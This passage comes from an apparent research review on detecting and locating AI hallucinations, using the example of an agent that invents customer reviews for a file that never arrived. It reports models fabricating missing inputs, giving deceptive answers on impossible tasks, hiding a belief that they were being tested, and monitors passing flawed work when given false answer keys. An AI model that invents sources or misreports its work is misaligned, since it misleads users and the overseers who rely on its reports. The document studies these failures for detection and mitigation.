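SmolLM2's activations scored higher than Mistral's in three cases and lower in two. The test set had only 57 hallucination starts among 11,914 tokens, and the researchers ran the experiment once, so these differences could easily be chance. The detectors also missed most starts. The best classifier detected about 11 of the 57 using SmolLM2's activations and about 12 using Mistral's, and more than half of its flags were wrong with either model.

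Even a tie would matter, though, because SmolLM2 has no access to Mistral's internal state, so whatever its activations reveal must come from the text. This weakens the argument that probes detect something that isn't in the text, at least for these small models. It also makes the method more practical, since a company could use an open model to check text from a closed one. The current version uses so much memory that Gupta and Buscaldi restrict it to checking finished text.

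They had also picked the layers where activations for normal and hallucinated text differed most. In a later check on SmolLM2, a random set of layers did about as well or better, which suggests that the signal is spread through much of the network.

### Benchmarks that give away the answer

The most serious criticism of this research is that many probes score well because of how researchers built the test sets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets, running all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other open models.

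In four of the test sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can rely on differences in wording without learning what happens when a model invents. To show this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the wording of the answers. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on the same set. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT's AUC fell to 0.62.

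The other two test sets use answers that a model wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, DRIFT and a simpler probe from 2023 called SAPLMA both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. Most of the other methods did far worse.

So some probes withstand the criticism, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests. The paper reports that the wording baseline is at chance on HaluBench, but its full results give that baseline an AUC of 0.77. If 0.77 is right, DRIFT's advantage over the baseline is about 0.14.

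On RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their full results include a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much the activations vary across ten answers to the same prompt. They do not explain the discrepancy.

These results seem to conflict with those of Snel and Oh, who got an AUC of about 0.8 on RAGTruth from the uncertainty at the first hallucinated token, but they scored individual tokens, while PARALLAX scored whole answers. DRIFT averages activations over the answer, which could easily hide a hallucination of six to eight tokens. An answer about a missing file might be easier to detect, since almost all of it is invented, but PARALLAX did not test that.

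Probes also transferred poorly between test sets. DRIFT scored 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench. When it was trained on RAGTruth instead, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below chance. A company that trains a probe on a public test set therefore has little reason to expect it to work on customer reviews.

Training a probe for missing files can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 summaries of real review files and 1,000 that a model invented with no file. The probe could separate them perfectly by detecting whether the context contains a file, which the upload record already shows. It might then also flag an honest reply such as "I see no attachment".

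A better training set would leave the file out of every request and include both cases where the model invents reviews and cases where it says the reviews are missing. The probe would have to read the activations just before the answer begins, because after that it could infer the label from the answer's wording.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its builder trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score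 badly.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. If a file were missing, the description from such a tool might mention that no reviews are present, even if nobody had trained a probe to look for this.

The description could also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model writes the descriptions and that training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret, so they checked their audit's findings with independent methods. The findings of a monitor that reads thousands of answers a day would rarely be checked that way.

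In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

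## Whether the first unsupported step can be found

People can catch the first unsupported step only if they can say which step it is. Researchers use "first" to mean either the earliest false statement or the earliest step whose correction would have turned a wrong result into a right one. These can be several steps apart, and the second meaning assumes that a right result exists, which is a problem when the file is missing.

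### Two meanings of "first"

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, use the first sense. They looked for the earliest false step in solutions to physics problems. In an example they gave their annotators, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 then contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. Annotators have to mark step 2. The researchers chose this rule to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about which mistake caused the wrong answer.

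People who study failed AI agents usually prefer the second sense, because they want to know what to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a "decisive error" if correcting it turns failure into success. When several qualify, they take the earliest. In the physics example, step 7 would be the decisive error if the height cancelled out of the final answer.

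*HPFA* (2026) uses the same convention and treats any later repairable step as a consequence of the first. *DeFA* (2026) also requires that a correct alternative was feasible at that point.

### The definition on a five-step example

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, give a formal version for AI agents. Let y be the agent's answer, y* the correct answer, and y⁽ᵗ⁾ the answer after someone replaces step t with a correct version and reruns everything that follows. The set of responsible steps is

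H = {t : y ≠ y* and y⁽ᵗ⁾ = y*}

and the first responsible step is the smallest t in H.

Suppose that the kettle company's review file does arrive this time. It holds 400 reviews, of which 120 are favourable, so the correct answer is 30%. The agent answers 70%:

| Step | What the agent does | Corrected version | Answer after rerun | In H? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that the reviews are from 2024 | They are from 2025 | 70% | No |
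| 2 | Loads ten reviews and treats them as the whole file | Loads all 400 | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | Counts seven favourable reviews | Notices the other 390 and counts 120 | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | Calculates 7 ÷ 10 | Calculates 120 ÷ 400 | 30% | Yes |
| 5 | Answers "70%" | Answers "30%" | 30% | Yes |

The first responsible step is step 2, although the earliest false statement is in step 1. Correcting the year in step 1 changes nothing, because the agent still loads only ten reviews.

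That last assumption may not hold, because a rerun generates step 2 afresh and the agent might load the whole file this time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, define the decisive step as the earliest one where some correction makes at least one successful continuation possible. If the agent loads the whole file in 30% of reruns, ten reruns from a corrected step 1 have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% chance of producing at least one right answer. Step 1 would then be labelled the decisive step, even though its mistake about the year was harmless. Requiring most of the reruns to succeed would avoid this.

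Ten annotators judged which step was responsible in the AgentHallu dataset by reading each trajectory, with help from model-written solutions. When a suspicious step had inherited its error, they traced the error back to where it started.

### When there is no correct answer to recover

In the original kettle example the file never arrives, so the model can't reach the true percentage. No correction at any step can give y⁽ᵗ⁾ = y*, so the set H is empty and the formula fails to identify a responsible step. If the lost file happened to be 70% favourable, y would equal y*, and the run wouldn't count as a hallucination.

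The kettle company should want the agent to report that the file is missing. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that ended without a task-completing response, for example because the agent lacked permission to use a tool. They had a sensible reason, since such failures deceive nobody and are easy to spot, but their benchmark therefore leaves out that kind of outcome too.

Looking for the earliest false statement can also miss unsupported claims. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false merely because it was unsupported. Under that rule, "The file contains ten reviews" would count as a false claim about the problem, but "most buyers like how fast the kettle boils" might pass.

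The employee could also be blamed, because the request mentioned "the attached customer reviews" when nothing was attached. In one AgentHallu trajectory, a user told the agent that a rockhopper penguin was a king penguin, and the annotators chose the step where that claim was introduced. Blaming the employee would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone build a detector for the model's output. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a more useful rule, which is to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still introduced the error. The kettle model had enough information, because its context contained no reviews.

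A definition suited to missing inputs would need four things:

1. A record, kept outside the model, of what had arrived before each step.
2. A set of acceptable endings instead of one correct answer. The model could report that the file is missing, ask for it, or give a figure that it clearly labels as a guess.
3. A test of whether a step relies on material that isn't in the record, even if that material is plausible or turns out to be true.
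4. Several reruns from each corrected step, with a minimum share that must end acceptably.

The first unsupported step would then be the earliest step that relies on missing material and that, if corrected, usually leads to an acceptable ending. In the kettle example this is step 1, where the model proceeds as if the file were there. The corrected version is "I see no attachment". If the model never writes step 1 down, the earliest visible candidate is its first sentence about what the reviews contain.

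Researchers could label such a dataset with fairly little work, because if they removed the file themselves, they would know that every claim about its contents was unsupported. The benchmarks below start from wrong answers to questions that have correct answers, so their results are indirect evidence about cases where a file is missing.

### How often annotators agree

Labelling ordinary failures is slow and uncertain. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the 184 failure logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. In AgentHallu, annotators initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

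Agreement was lower for the physics solutions. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs chose the same step 43.4% of the time and were within one step 64.3% of the time. In the main study, physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models debated to label all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

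Strong models also disagree with each other. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed agent runs. All the valid answers agreed for 766 runs, about half, and 384 runs needed manual review. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

Some of a method's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the label, but this doesn't explain most of them. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted answers within one step of the label, scores rose, but by no more than chance would produce when more answers count as correct.

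### How often models find the step

The logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected form a benchmark called Who&When. They come from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that need web searches, files or code. Of the 184 logs, 126 are short, with at most ten steps, and 58 come from a more elaborate hand-built system and run to as many as 130 steps. The researchers had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

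| Method | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, answer given | Long logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Reads the whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Reads one step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly picks the half with the error | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 14.2% is the average accuracy when reading the log one step at a time. When the answer wasn't provided, all three methods did worse than random guessing on short logs. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

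Newer models do far better. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the short logs to GPT-5.5, which found the decisive step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for a random baseline. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated runs. So models from late 2026 still miss about half of the decisive steps in logs of ten steps or fewer.

AgentHallu has 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, a hallucination led to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the standard prompt, finding the responsible step 41.1% of the time. Random guessing scored 8.7%, and the eight open-weight models averaged 10.9%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

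These scores are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary runs, because the researchers excluded every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave identical verdicts.

Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% for guessing. This category includes runs where the agent should have called a tool but didn't, which leaves no false sentence to point at. Such an omission is close to analysing data that nobody fetched.

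One AgentHallu trajectory closely resembles the analysis of a fabricated input. The agent had to identify an academic publisher, guessed "Elsevier" in step 1 and wrote the guess into its plan. It later searched for support, found none, and answered "Elsevier" anyway. The annotators placed the error at step 1. Qwen3-32B correctly labelled the answer unfounded but placed the error at step 4, where the agent stated its conclusion.

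### Using a complaint as the starting point

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, work backwards from a user's complaint. In their illustration, an agent decides at step 5 not to check a configuration file and assumes that a parameter is 40. It reuses that value at step 12 and presents the result at step 20. The user then objects that the file specifies 42. SIRCA works through four stages:

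1. It divides the trajectory into steps.
2. It finds the complaint and the earlier output that the complaint is about.
3. A language model labels candidate steps as introducing the error, passing it on, displaying it and so on. It can also propose an action that the agent should have taken but didn't. The software links these into a graph that leads to the complaint.
4. The model proposes repairs, and the software estimates how much of the error's path to the complaint each one would block.

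It never reruns the agent, so it can be used when a rerun would be expensive or would repeat a real action such as deleting a file. But the repairs are hypothetical, and a language model judges whether they would work.

On Who&When's short logs, SIRCA found the exact step 44.4% of the time and came within one step 56.9% of the time. The previous best method found the exact step about 32.5% of the time. On the long logs, SIRCA averaged 26.9% across five underlying models, and more capable models weren't reliably better. The logs have no user complaints, so the researchers wrote them from information about the failures. SIRCA's final stage also used the correct answer.

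SIRCA was also tested on 50 telecoms trajectories with real complaints, where more than one step could be a cause. It found at least one annotated cause in 47.3% of them, but on average only 19.6% of the steps it flagged were annotated causes, compared with about 23% for simpler methods.

A user's complaint is a good place to start looking for the first unsupported step if the user knows what the source says. Someone who has the real kettle reviews might object that most of them are about the power cord, but a manager who sees only the advice to redesign the lid can't tell whether the reviews support it.

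### Certifying a cause by rerunning the task

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, do rerun the agent. They gave 346 questions about proteins to an agent based on the model Intern-S1-Pro, and the agent failed on 141. For each failure, a second agent checks the claims in the trajectory against literature and the web, and lists those that several independent sources refute. A third agent replaces one or more of these claims with corrections. The original agent then continues from the edited step, with all earlier steps left unchanged. If the new answer is correct, the system treats the edited claims as the cause of the failure. If not, it tries other claims until the answer is correct or it runs out of attempts.

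This produced a certified cause for 65 of the 141 failures (46.1%). The reported repair rate was 36.1% for the 36 errors of fact and 48.5% for the 68 errors in connecting evidence to an answer. With so few cases, the gap could easily be chance.

A certificate of this kind is better evidence than a judge's opinion, but it can also arise by chance. If an agent had a 10% chance of getting the answer right on any rerun, regardless of the edit, at least one of five reruns would succeed 41% of the time. Comparing edited reruns with unedited ones would show how much of the 46.1% is due to the corrections.

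The method would also work poorly on the kettle reviews. No scientific paper refutes the claim that seven of ten customers liked a particular kettle, so the claim would never be listed as an error. To catch it, the checking agent would need the upload record as one of its sources.

### What an answer key adds

Most of these methods do better, or are only defined, when someone supplies the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested what a monitor does with that answer. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions:

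- 130 had a correct answer and no false step.
- 83 had a wrong answer.
- 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step.

Eight models then acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions. Each had to decide whether a solution contained an error and name the first false step. With no answer key, their average balanced accuracy was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving them an answer marked as unverified raised it to 0.712, and giving them one marked as known to be correct raised it to 0.796.

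The improvement came mainly from comparing final answers with the trusted key. With the key, monitors caught 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. For solutions that reached a correct answer through a false step, their detection rate fell by 8.3 points, though the margin of error includes zero. A program that ignored the steps and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the key would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be (83/107 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888, higher than the monitors' average.

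The key helped less with finding the error than with noticing that one existed:

| Where the monitors' flags fell in flawed solutions | No key | Trusted key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first false step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On it | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| After it | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No usable flag | 38.3% | 16.5% |

In a second experiment, seven of the monitors received a false answer key while the solutions stayed the same. When the key repeated a solution's own wrong answer, the monitors flagged the solution 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without a key. With the matching false key, it passed 98 of those solutions as sound. Even the strongest monitors missed more errors with the false key. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions with no key and 19.2% with the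 false one.

A false answer key could also lead to false reports of errors. When the key contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and 82.9% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labels show no mistake.

Nobody has a true key for a file that never arrived. Unless the kettle company's checker can consult the upload record, it is therefore in the weakest honest condition, which scored 0.637. It could also end up with a false key by accident, for example if last quarter's dashboard showed 70% or a second agent had already copied the invented 70% into a report. A checker that treats this figure as confirmed may well pass the invented reviews because their conclusion matches. Carefully prepared material can contain false keys too. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically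 defective.

The evidence on right answers with bad reasoning is thinner than the rest. The argument for the final answer failed in only two of the 24 solutions, while the others contained side remarks, repaired mistakes or slips that didn't affect the result. One of the two was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model chose "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity, but the frequency does fall. A mirage that gets the diagnosis right likewise reaches a correct answer through reasoning that doesn't support it.

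### What a half-accurate locator can do

A method that finds the right step about half the time is useful for debugging, because a developer who reads the flagged step and its neighbours will often find the fault faster than by reading the whole log. Patterns across many runs are more dependable than single verdicts. On Who&When's long logs, all three original methods correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors overall, although they rarely found the exact step. If a company's software kept losing attachments at the same point, even a mediocre method might reveal the pattern after a few hundred runs.

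Automatic repair needs more accuracy than this. If a system had deleted everything from the flagged step onwards in the physics study, the first error would have remained in 59% of flawed solutions without a key and 51% with one, because the flag came too late or not at all. The Elsevier guess would also have survived, because Qwen3-32B flagged a later step, step 4. A late flag may be worse than none if people assume that everything before it has been checked and found correct.

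When the whole source is invented, the company discards the entire answer, so it only needs to know that some claim about the file is unsupported. Models are better at detecting this than at locating the step responsible. On AgentHallu, GPT-5 had an average F1 score of 70.2% for judging whether a trajectory contained a hallucination, but located the responsible step only 32.7% of the time.

### Finding the step while the model is still working

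Finding an error after a run has ended doesn't show that anyone could have caught it during the run. An investigator usually knows that the run failed, may know the right answer and can read what happened after the error. A live monitor has none of this information and has to judge every step.

Results conflict on whether monitors can find the first unsupported step. Yeadon and colleagues had monitors read physics solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of first errors they located exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. False alarms also accumulated from step to step, mostly for the weaker monitors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

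The same restriction helped on AgentHallu. Liu and colleagues showed models one more step at a time and stopped when the model first flagged a hallucination, which is effectively a live test. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 42.7% of cases, up from 32.7% when it read the whole trajectory at once. Its score for judging whether a trajectory contained a hallucination fell only slightly, from 70.2% to 68.5%, so the gain didn't come simply from flagging hallucinations everywhere. The step-by-step method used more than three times as many tokens. Long agent logs contain a lot of distracting tool output, and hiding later steps may help a model focus on the current one.

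Training may improve live detection further. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,300 successful and failed agent trajectories. The training data included pairs of extracts, one ending just before the decisive error and the other ending with it. The correct response was to raise an alarm only for the second. The trained model beat much larger ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at raising the alarm on the correct step, and its alarms were on average about a third as far from that step as the best rival's. The researchers planted some of the errors and used language models to label the others, so the result may not fully apply to natural failures.

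Zhao and colleagues tried the easier task of using the structure of a run's opening part to predict whether the run would fail. On software tasks, one method reached an AUC of 0.742 after the first quarter of the run. But a model that used only the run's size reached 0.794, because failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter. On a second collection, where agents use tools to help customers, no method reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70. A live monitor also can't be set to act a quarter of the way through a run, because the run's length isn't known until it ends.

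Hindsight helps much less when the model has invented the contents of a missing file. The company may never learn that the answer was wrong, and reading the later steps reveals little because they are consistent with the invented reviews. The upload record would show whether the file was uploaded, but a checker can read that record during the run as easily as an investigator can afterwards.

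## Whether catching the fabrication early prevents the rest

Suppose a checker reads the upload record while the kettle model is still working, and flags the ten invented reviews before the model summarises them. The flag alone prevents nothing, because the model will carry on with steps 3 to 5 unless something intervenes. There are four main ways to intervene:

| Response | In the kettle example |
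|---|---|
| Stop and ask for the file | The software discards the reviews and asks the employee to attach the file |
| Delete and regenerate | The software removes the reviews, and the model starts again, still without a file |
| Steer the activations | The software alters the model's internal numbers to make an invention less likely |
| Train the model | The developer has already rewarded the model for admitting such gaps, so ideally it never writes the reviews |

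Stopping works however the model behaves, because ordinary code can end the run and show a fixed message. But somebody has to be there to answer the message. If the summary is part of a nightly job, the software can only report an error and leave the summary out, which is still better than filing "70% positive". The other three responses depend on the model producing something acceptable.

### Deleting the invention and trying again

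If the software deletes a fabrication and tries again, the model receives the same context that led it to invent reviews the first time. Suppose it invents them in 60% of attempts, and a detector catches 90% of the inventions and never flags an honest reply. If the software stops at the first flag, 6% of requests end in an undetected fabrication. If it retries until the detector raises no flag, 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%, do, assuming that the attempts are independent. The share rises because each retry gives the model another chance to write an invention that the detector misses. Telling the model that no file arrived would probably help, but the software can do that only if it has checked the upload record.

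Deleting an error still seems better than leaving it in and adding a correction. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in the context bias a model's later reasoning even when an outside signal marks them as errors or the model recognises them. Having the model clean up its context first helped only partly. In the running-total experiments described earlier, removing old turns also made models more accurate.

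*ACR* (2026) describes two ways to repair a conversation without appending a correction. The software can rewrite a false statement in place, or cut the history back to the last point before things went wrong. Nobody can rewrite the kettle reviews correctly without the file, so cutting the history back is the only option here.

Some second-hand evidence supports acting early. According to *CoRefine* (2026), Feng and others (2025, a different team from the one that reran the protein questions) found that models failed to correct errors in their reasoning more than half the time, and that early factual corrections worked best. But those corrections replaced a false fact with a true one.

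Deleting a model's fabricated output sometimes doesn't fix the problem, because the cause is in the context it was given. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documented four fabrications by an AI agent in everyday use. In all four, the surrounding software had given the model bad context, such as error logs saved in a cache or old alerts left in the chat history. A fresh attempt would have started from the same material. The remedy was to clean the context before the model received it and to label where each part came from.

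### Telling the model that its source does not exist

A direct test would be to let a model invent a file and analyse it, then tell it that the file never existed and count how many claims it withdraws. Another would be to delete the invented passage and check whether the model still makes the later claims. No published experiment appears to have done either.

In the closest study, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) withdrew a real piece of evidence partway through a conversation. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. Candidate B has priority, so the model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement about priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same if B also has the highest score, and change otherwise.

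They ran this on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, along with three harder tasks. These are the average shares of correct answers when the models answered without writing out any reasoning:

| Task | First answer | After withdrawal, answer should change | After withdrawal, answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
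| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 81.3% | 30.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 42.3% | 28.6% |

The missing kettle file is a case where the answer should change, because nothing else supports the 70%. The 93.1% is therefore encouraging, though the ProofWriter figure is less than half that, partly because the models found that task hard from the start. The low scores in the last column suggest that models often drop an answer because someone withdrew one reason for it, and don't check what else supports it. In the kettle case, a model might likewise drop a true remark about limescale along with the invented percentage.

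A short written explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points on average in cases where the answer should not change. Fine-tuning on a task raised accuracy in those cases by 32 to 53 points. But training on the candidate task alone added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so the models may mostly have learned the pattern of each task.

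Park and colleagues told the models exactly what to withdraw. Without such a prompt, models seldom retract their wrong answers. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave each of three small open models a question such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", followed by one of that model's own wrong answers, and let it continue. They kept only answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked separately. The best model retracted about 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions, and the worst retracted 1.5% on another.

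### Steering the activations

To steer a model, researchers add a chosen list of numbers to its activations as it runs. If a probe has found a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, pushing the activations along that direction might turn one into the other. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions:

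1. They trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations from position 0, just before the answer begins, to position 4, four tokens into it.
2. They subtracted the average activations for one group of answers from the average for the other to get a direction, v.
3. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the activations h at position 0 to h + αv. They tried six values of α, from −3 to 3 standard deviations.
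4. The model then wrote its answer, and they counted how many wrong answers became right.

None did in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Changing the layer or the way the models picked tokens made no difference.

An exact zero is a little suspicious, because a model that samples its tokens at random should sometimes answer correctly on a second attempt even without steering, especially one like Qwen2.5-7B, which got 64% of the questions right. A fault in the intervention or the scoring could also produce a zero, so the experiment needs repeating.

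The test is also limited as evidence about missing files. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes. Steering the model's activations cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and it could not recover the customers' reviews either. The kettle company needs the model to say that it doesn't have the reviews, and the experiment did not measure whether steering makes a model admit what it lacks.

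The probes themselves were weak. The table compares them with output confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its own answer:

| Model | Best probe AUC | Output confidence AUC | Probe AUC, position 0 | Probe AUC, position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million) | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
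| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 | 0.601 |

Output confidence outperformed the probe in every model from 410 million parameters up, by as much as 0.101 (the paper's text gives 0.157). But the probe has the advantage that it can flag an invention before the model writes anything. In three of the four largest models, the probe's signal was strongest before writing began and then faded, which would favour catching an invention at the start.

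The evidence for this fading is weak. The smallest p-value was 0.012, for Pythia-1.4B. This result doesn't survive a Holm correction for testing seven models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007, although Roy and colleagues write that it does. They also conclude that models below 400 million parameters carry no reliable signal, but the best probe for GPT-2 Small, one of those models, did slightly better than the best probes for both 7-billion-parameter models.

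An AUC of 0.63 before the answer begins is also too low for most uses. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers would catch only about 12% of wrong ones.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026) found a stronger signal but no better control. The study tested three medical models and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Its probes separated hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. Probes that read 500 randomly chosen neurons did almost as well, so the signal is spread widely through the layer.

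The three medical models' scores may partly reflect the mix of questions. Meditron-7B, for instance, hallucinated on 74% of one question set and 5% of another, so a probe could score well by detecting which set a question came from. Within the two largest sets, the AUC for Meditron was only about 0.6, while Llama's was at least 0.79 within every set.

The researchers then altered the neurons most associated with hallucination and, for comparison, random neurons. Altering the chosen neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their scale and altering the random ones changed it by 0.008, a difference that could be chance. Stronger steering did not make answers more accurate. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit, although some had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test portion, too few to detect a modest effect.

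Yang and Jia got a very different result when they tried to make models admit their errors. They used the direction in a model's activations that separates right from wrong answers on other trivia questions, which they interpret as the model's belief about its answer. Pushing the activations at the end of an answer towards "wrong" made all three models retract the answer more than 70% of the time, and pushing the other way nearly eliminated retractions. When they steered one model at the mistaken token in its faulty maths solutions, it reached the right final answer in 20% of cases.

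The 70% covers right answers as well as wrong ones, so many of these retractions were themselves mistakes. Still, steering can apparently produce an admission even if it can't supply a missing fact. The studies of familiar and unfamiliar names support this, since changing certain activations made models decline to answer. Software could steer a model this way only after the upload record shows that no file arrived, and it could then just as easily stop the run.

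### Training on missing inputs

OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that content was missing, and also for admitting when it could not complete other tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a lack of network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors.

The table sets the missing-chart and broken-browser results given earlier beside two others from OpenAI. The last column shows how much the failure rate fell, relative to o3's:

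| Test | o3 failure rate | gpt-5-thinking failure rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three rows show deceptive responses. The last row shows unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway, which is 100% minus its recall. Recall rose only from 0.44 to 0.53.

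The most natural explanation is that gpt-5-thinking learned to handle situations like those in its training, but that little of this carried over to other unanswerable questions. The comparison can't prove this, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also gives a single recall figure for the whole benchmark, so the questions with missing information may have improved more than the rest. Narrow learning would be enough for the kettle company, because a lost attachment is close to what the model was trained on.

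### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, many of which have little to do with missing files. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or ask about events after the model's training. Others leave out something essential. For example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

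In the test closest to a lost attachment, the researchers removed everything except the final question from a group of maths and science problems. Models often invented the missing details and solved the problem they had made up.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. Giving them more room to reason generally made them more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining. They often expressed doubt in their chains of thought, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. In these cases, the model has an early warning but doesn't act on it.

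A system prompt listing situations in which to abstain helped both kinds of model, without many more needless refusals. Such a prompt is easy to try, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem and suggest adding more requests with missing context to the training data. The first stage of training after pretraining made one open model worse at noticing missing context, perhaps because such requests were rare in the data.

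The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, published scores for three newer ones, using one dataset from each category. The figures are recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained:

| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |
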